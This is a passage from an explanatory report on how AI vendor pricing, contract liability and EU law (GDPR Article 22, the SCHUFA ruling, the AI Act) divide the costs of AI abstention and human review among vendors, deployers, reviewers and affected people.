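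The Public Law Project later began a legal challenge. Its claims include indirect discrimination by nationality and a failure to meet the government's duty to promote equality, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public Law Project announces legal challenge against Home Office algorithm*. The charity also quotes a tribunal as agreeing that "there will be some indirect discrimination" in the system. The BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* reports that the Home Office declined to comment on the details. openDemocracy notes that the Home Office had agreed to keep a "human in the loop". None of these accounts shows whether the Home Office was still using the tool in 2026.

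Human involvement helps only the couples whom a person considers. The Home Office would have to audit a random sample of the couples the tool rates green to find out how many of their marriages are shams. This would put genuine couples through an investigation, whereas a hospital can audit mammograms without disturbing the patients.

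## How contracts, payment rules and liability divide the cost

A vendor can charge per user, per case or per answer, so two deployers with the same abstention rate can get very different bills. The contract can also change the abstention rate, because it determines whether the vendor gains or loses money when the system passes a case to a person.

### Paying by the user, the case or the answer

Customer support is the easiest place to compare these rules, because vendors publish their prices. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists unlimited employee use for $125 per user per month, customer conversations for $2 each, and a ready-made Help Agent for $2 per issue it resolves. Fin, a support agent from the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution.

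The table shows the vendor's bill for 10,000 conversations, assuming that every conversation the software keeps counts as resolved. The flat fee is hypothetical, because Salesforce's licence covers only use by employees.

| Payment rule | Bill at 50% abstention | Bill at 20% abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $2 per conversation | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $2 per resolution | $10,000 | $16,000 |
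| $0.99 per resolution | $4,950 | $7,920 |
| $0.99 per resolution and per configured handoff | $9,900 | $9,900 |

If each deferred conversation takes $10 of staff time, the deployer also pays its own staff $50,000 at 50% abstention and $20,000 at 20%.

With a fee per conversation, the deployer pays twice for every deferral, $2 to the vendor and $10 to its staff. This can also happen with a fee per resolution, as the last row of the table shows. Since 12 March 2026, Intercom has charged $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the deployer designed to end in a handoff. For instance, Fin might collect the details of a disputed payment and then pass the customer to the billing team. Handoffs are free if Fin can't answer or the customer asks for a person. The $0.99 is worth paying if the details Fin collects cut the cost of the $10 review by at least a tenth.

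A fee per resolution is cheaper than a fee per conversation when coverage is below the per-conversation price divided by the per-resolution price. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* puts the break-even coverage at about 80% for the prices it compares, although Fin has a commercial interest in the result.

These rules also give vendors different incentives. Under a flat licence, the vendor's income is fixed but it pays for the computing power used for each answer, so it saves money if the system abstains more or uses a cheaper model. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) warns that subscriptions can encourage lower quality for this reason. The vendor still has to persuade the customer to renew, however.

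A vendor paid per conversation earns the same whether the system answers or defers. *Pricing the AI Agent Economy* (Jiang, 2024) argues that this removes the temptation to push partial solutions or avoid hard cases. Jiang works for Decagon, which sells support agents under both rules and reports that most of its customers choose to pay per conversation.

A fee per resolution gives the vendor the strongest reason to abstain less. At $0.99 per resolution, a vendor whose system answered the 5,000 cases it abstained on would earn another $4,950. But in the earlier cost example, answering everything raised the combined cost of errors and reviews by $20,000.

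### When silence counts as success

The vendor's incentive also depends on what counts as a resolution. Intercom charges for Fin when a customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence counts as leaving. Intercom therefore earns as much from a customer who believes a wrong answer as from one who gets the right answer. It also earns as much from a customer who gives up in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over the conversation.

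Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, but a complaint by phone might not cancel it. The terms are inconsistent about customers who ask for a person. Intercom promises not to charge in that case, but elsewhere the terms allow a charge if Fin is set to collect more information first and the customer then stops replying.

Salesforce doesn't charge for its Help Agent if the customer asks for a person or gives negative feedback. The company reports that its software resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. That figure doesn't measure how many customers got a correct answer, because a customer can leave with a wrong one and give no feedback.

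### Charging the vendor for wrong answers

Refunds alone do not give a vendor a good reason to have its system abstain. If the vendor loses only its $0.99 fee when an answer is wrong, it is no worse off than if the system had deferred, apart from the cost of running the software, so it may as well have the system try every case.

A penalty for wrong answers can fix this. If the vendor earns a fee for each answer and pays a penalty for each error, answering is profitable when the probability of error is below the fee divided by the penalty. With a $0.99 fee, a penalty of about $7.60 gives the vendor the threshold that was best in the earlier cost example, a 13% chance of error.

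The vendor's threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the fee, so the penalty can be much smaller than the harm. If the vendor had to pay the full $200 cost of each error and still earned only $0.99 per answer, it would answer only when the chance of error was below 0.5%. On the 5,000 cases it currently answers, it would earn $4,950 and owe $10,000 in penalties, so it would probably abstain far more or raise its price.

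The deployer also has to find the errors. If it finds only 30% of them, the penalty per detected error has to rise to about $25 to have the same effect. *Teaming Up with AI* describes a cheaper way to check, in which the length of an AI's output determines whether the customer inspects the result further before paying. But if a few vendors dominate the market, only large customers may have the power to negotiate such terms.

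### Payment for a failed eye examination

US payers have had a billing code for autonomous retinal examinations, CPT 92229, since 2021. It covers taking the image and producing an "autonomous analysis and report". That wording does not settle whether a message that the photographs are unusable counts as a report, so payment for a failed examination may depend on the payer.

Clinics that don't use eye drops stand to lose more when payers don't cover failed examinations. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) gives ungradable rates of 12% to 43% without drops and 3.4% with them. If a payer pays $40 for a completed examination and nothing for a failed one, a clinic that examines 1,000 patients would lose $4,800 to $17,200 in fees without drops and $1,360 with them. The clinic would have a good reason to use drops or buy a better camera, but also a reason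 to avoid older patients and others whose eyes are hard to photograph.

If the payer covered failed examinations, it would pay for the attempt and then for an ophthalmologist's examination. The clinic would lose nothing by giving up after one bad photograph. Under either rule, the patient has to make a second trip and may face another charge.

### Liability for answers and deferrals

The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening software tested at Karlsburg, accepts contractual liability for its diagnostic errors. Hanhart and colleagues call this exceptional, because most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with physicians. Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for commercial radiology software typically make the clinician responsible for every resulting decision. They find it hard to see how this could apply to software that works without a clinician.

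A manufacturer has reasons to accept liability for autonomous answers. No eye specialist checks the result before the patient hears it, and a primary care doctor may be unable to judge the photograph. Clinics might therefore refuse to buy the software if they were liable for its mistakes. The manufacturer also knows the error rate better than any clinic and can spread the cost of claims over many customers.

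Abstention makes it cheaper for a manufacturer to accept liability for its system's wrong results. At Karlsburg, IDx-DR missed 18 patients with more than mild disease among those it gave a result, and it gave no result for another 130. If the manufacturer is liable only for wrong results, it is responsible for the 18 missed cases, and the clinic is responsible for getting the 130 examined. The ophthalmologist who examines those patients is then responsible for any mistake in the examination.

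Liability for missed disease also makes false alarms more attractive to the manufacturer. An unnecessary referral takes up the patient's time and costs the payer money, but it is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed disease. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that only 12% to 51% of positive results are correct at the disease rates typical of screening. A contract that covers missed disease should therefore also limit the share of patients whom the software refers or declines to grade.

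### How mock jurors judge radiologists

A contract between a vendor and a clinic does not decide whom a jury will blame. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Five versions of the story varied whether AI had also read the scan and whether it had agreed with the radiologist.

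When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist, according to AZmed, which sells radiology software. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, warned that missing something AI has found could be worse for a radiologist legally than missing it without AI. Participants were more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI, as Penn State notes in its summary of the study. They were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

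These results give radiologists a legal reason to follow the software even when they doubt it. A radiologist who agrees with the software when it wrongly clears a scan may be blamed less than one who rejects a correct alarm. Some radiologists may therefore order unnecessary tests because overruling an alarm feels too risky. If the deployer measures and records how often the software is wrong, radiologists could more easily defend a reasonable disagreement with it.

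Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a second experiment, which tested how the radiologist worked with the AI. Nearly 300 mock jurors, randomly divided into two groups, considered a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when they had reviewed it twice. With about 150 people in each group, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is roughly 11 points either way.

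The second review made the radiologist look more careful but did not help the patient, because the mistake was the same. Suppose one scan in 100,000 leads to a $1 million trial and a second review lowers the chance of losing by 22 percentage points. The legal saving averages $2.20 per scan, so a review that costs more would have to catch enough errors to justify the difference.

Both experiments used written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. Neither tested a system that abstained. Jurors might treat a deferral as if no AI had been involved, since the radiologist had no AI finding to ignore. Or they might see it as a warning that the scan was difficult and expect the radiologist to take more care.

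### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

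One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while flying it by hand. The disconnection was in effect an abstention, and it came when taking over was especially difficult.

Hanhart and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where clinicians can become "liability sinks" for AI decisions they have limited control over. Abstention can also make reviewers look worse than they are. In the 10,000-case example, a manager who compares the system's 1% error rate with the reviewers' 8% might blame the reviewers, even though the system would have done worse on the cases they reviewed.

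The reply to Elish is that a reviewer with enough time, information and authority does make the decision and should be responsible for it. Patients and applicants need someone who can explain and correct the decision, and responsibility gives reviewers a reason to be careful. This argument is most convincing for deferred cases, because the system gave no answer and the reviewer had to reach one.

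The argument for blaming the reviewer is much less convincing if the deployer allows only a minute per case or asks the reviewer to sign hundreds of the system's answers. A reviewer can still be at fault in those conditions, but the deployer chose the staffing and should bear most of the blame for errors that a reasonable workload would have prevented.

### Human review under EU data-protection law

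Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A deployer therefore needs reviewers for some of the cases the system answers as well as those it defers.

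In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as an automated decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it declined to give the details. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse. If only the lender's final step had counted as the decision, applicants could not have used Article 22 against the agency, and the lender might have been unable to explain the score.

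The ruling concerned a score produced by one company and a decision made by another, so applying it to a reviewer inside a single organisation takes some inference. But it suggests that a decision still counts as automated if the person who signs it almost always follows the system. Guidance from EU data-protection authorities also requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

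Reviewers may rarely disagree with the system because it is accurate, so a low rate of disagreement does not prove that they are rubber-stamping. The deployer would have better evidence that they check the system's answers if it could show that they catch planted errors. It has a stronger position on a deferred case if the reviewer sees no suggested answer or score, because the reviewer then has no output to follow.

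A proper review of a deferred case costs more than a quick sign-off. If the review costs $10 and the sign-off costs $1, a deployer with 5,000 deferred cases saves $45,000 by choosing sign-offs. People whose cases get only a sign-off may lose the protection that Article 22 is meant to give them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that deploys it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

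Awareness is a weak requirement because warnings about unreliable AI have not consistently stopped clinicians from following wrong advice. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither duty sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. At $10 a review, confirming each match would cost $20.

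Article 14 did not yet apply in early December 2026. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the date, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, credit and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Some systems for public authorities have until August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley.

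### Who pays under each arrangement

The table lists the main cost each party bears under each arrangement. A contract can combine several arrangements, such as a fee per resolution with no vendor liability.

| Arrangement | Vendor | Deployer | Reviewer | Person whose case it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | Money: running costs | Money: the licence and every review | Time: more cases if the vendor lets abstention rise | Time: longer waits if abstention rises |
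| Fee per case processed | Money: running costs, covered by a fee on every case | Money: a fee and a review for each deferral | Time: all deferred cases | Time: a wait after each deferral |
| Fee per case resolved | Money: unpaid work on most deferrals | Money: answers, reviews and some handoffs | Time: complaints about wrong answers | Harm: more wrong answers if the system abstains too little |
| Vendor liable for its answers | Money and blame: wrong answers | Money: more reviews if the vendor abstains to avoid claims | Blame: errors on deferred cases | Time: more referrals and longer waits |
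| Vendor disclaims liability | Little direct cost | Money: claims and insurance | Blame: errors on deferred cases and on answers they sign | Harm: errors the vendor has less reason to prevent |
| Quick human sign-off | Little direct cost | Money: legal claims if the review is not genuine | Blame: decisions they had no time to check | Harm: errors that a proper review would catch |
| Review with time and authority | Money: tools for effective oversight | Money: more staff and training | Time and blame: decisions they really made | Time: longer waits if there are too few reviewers |
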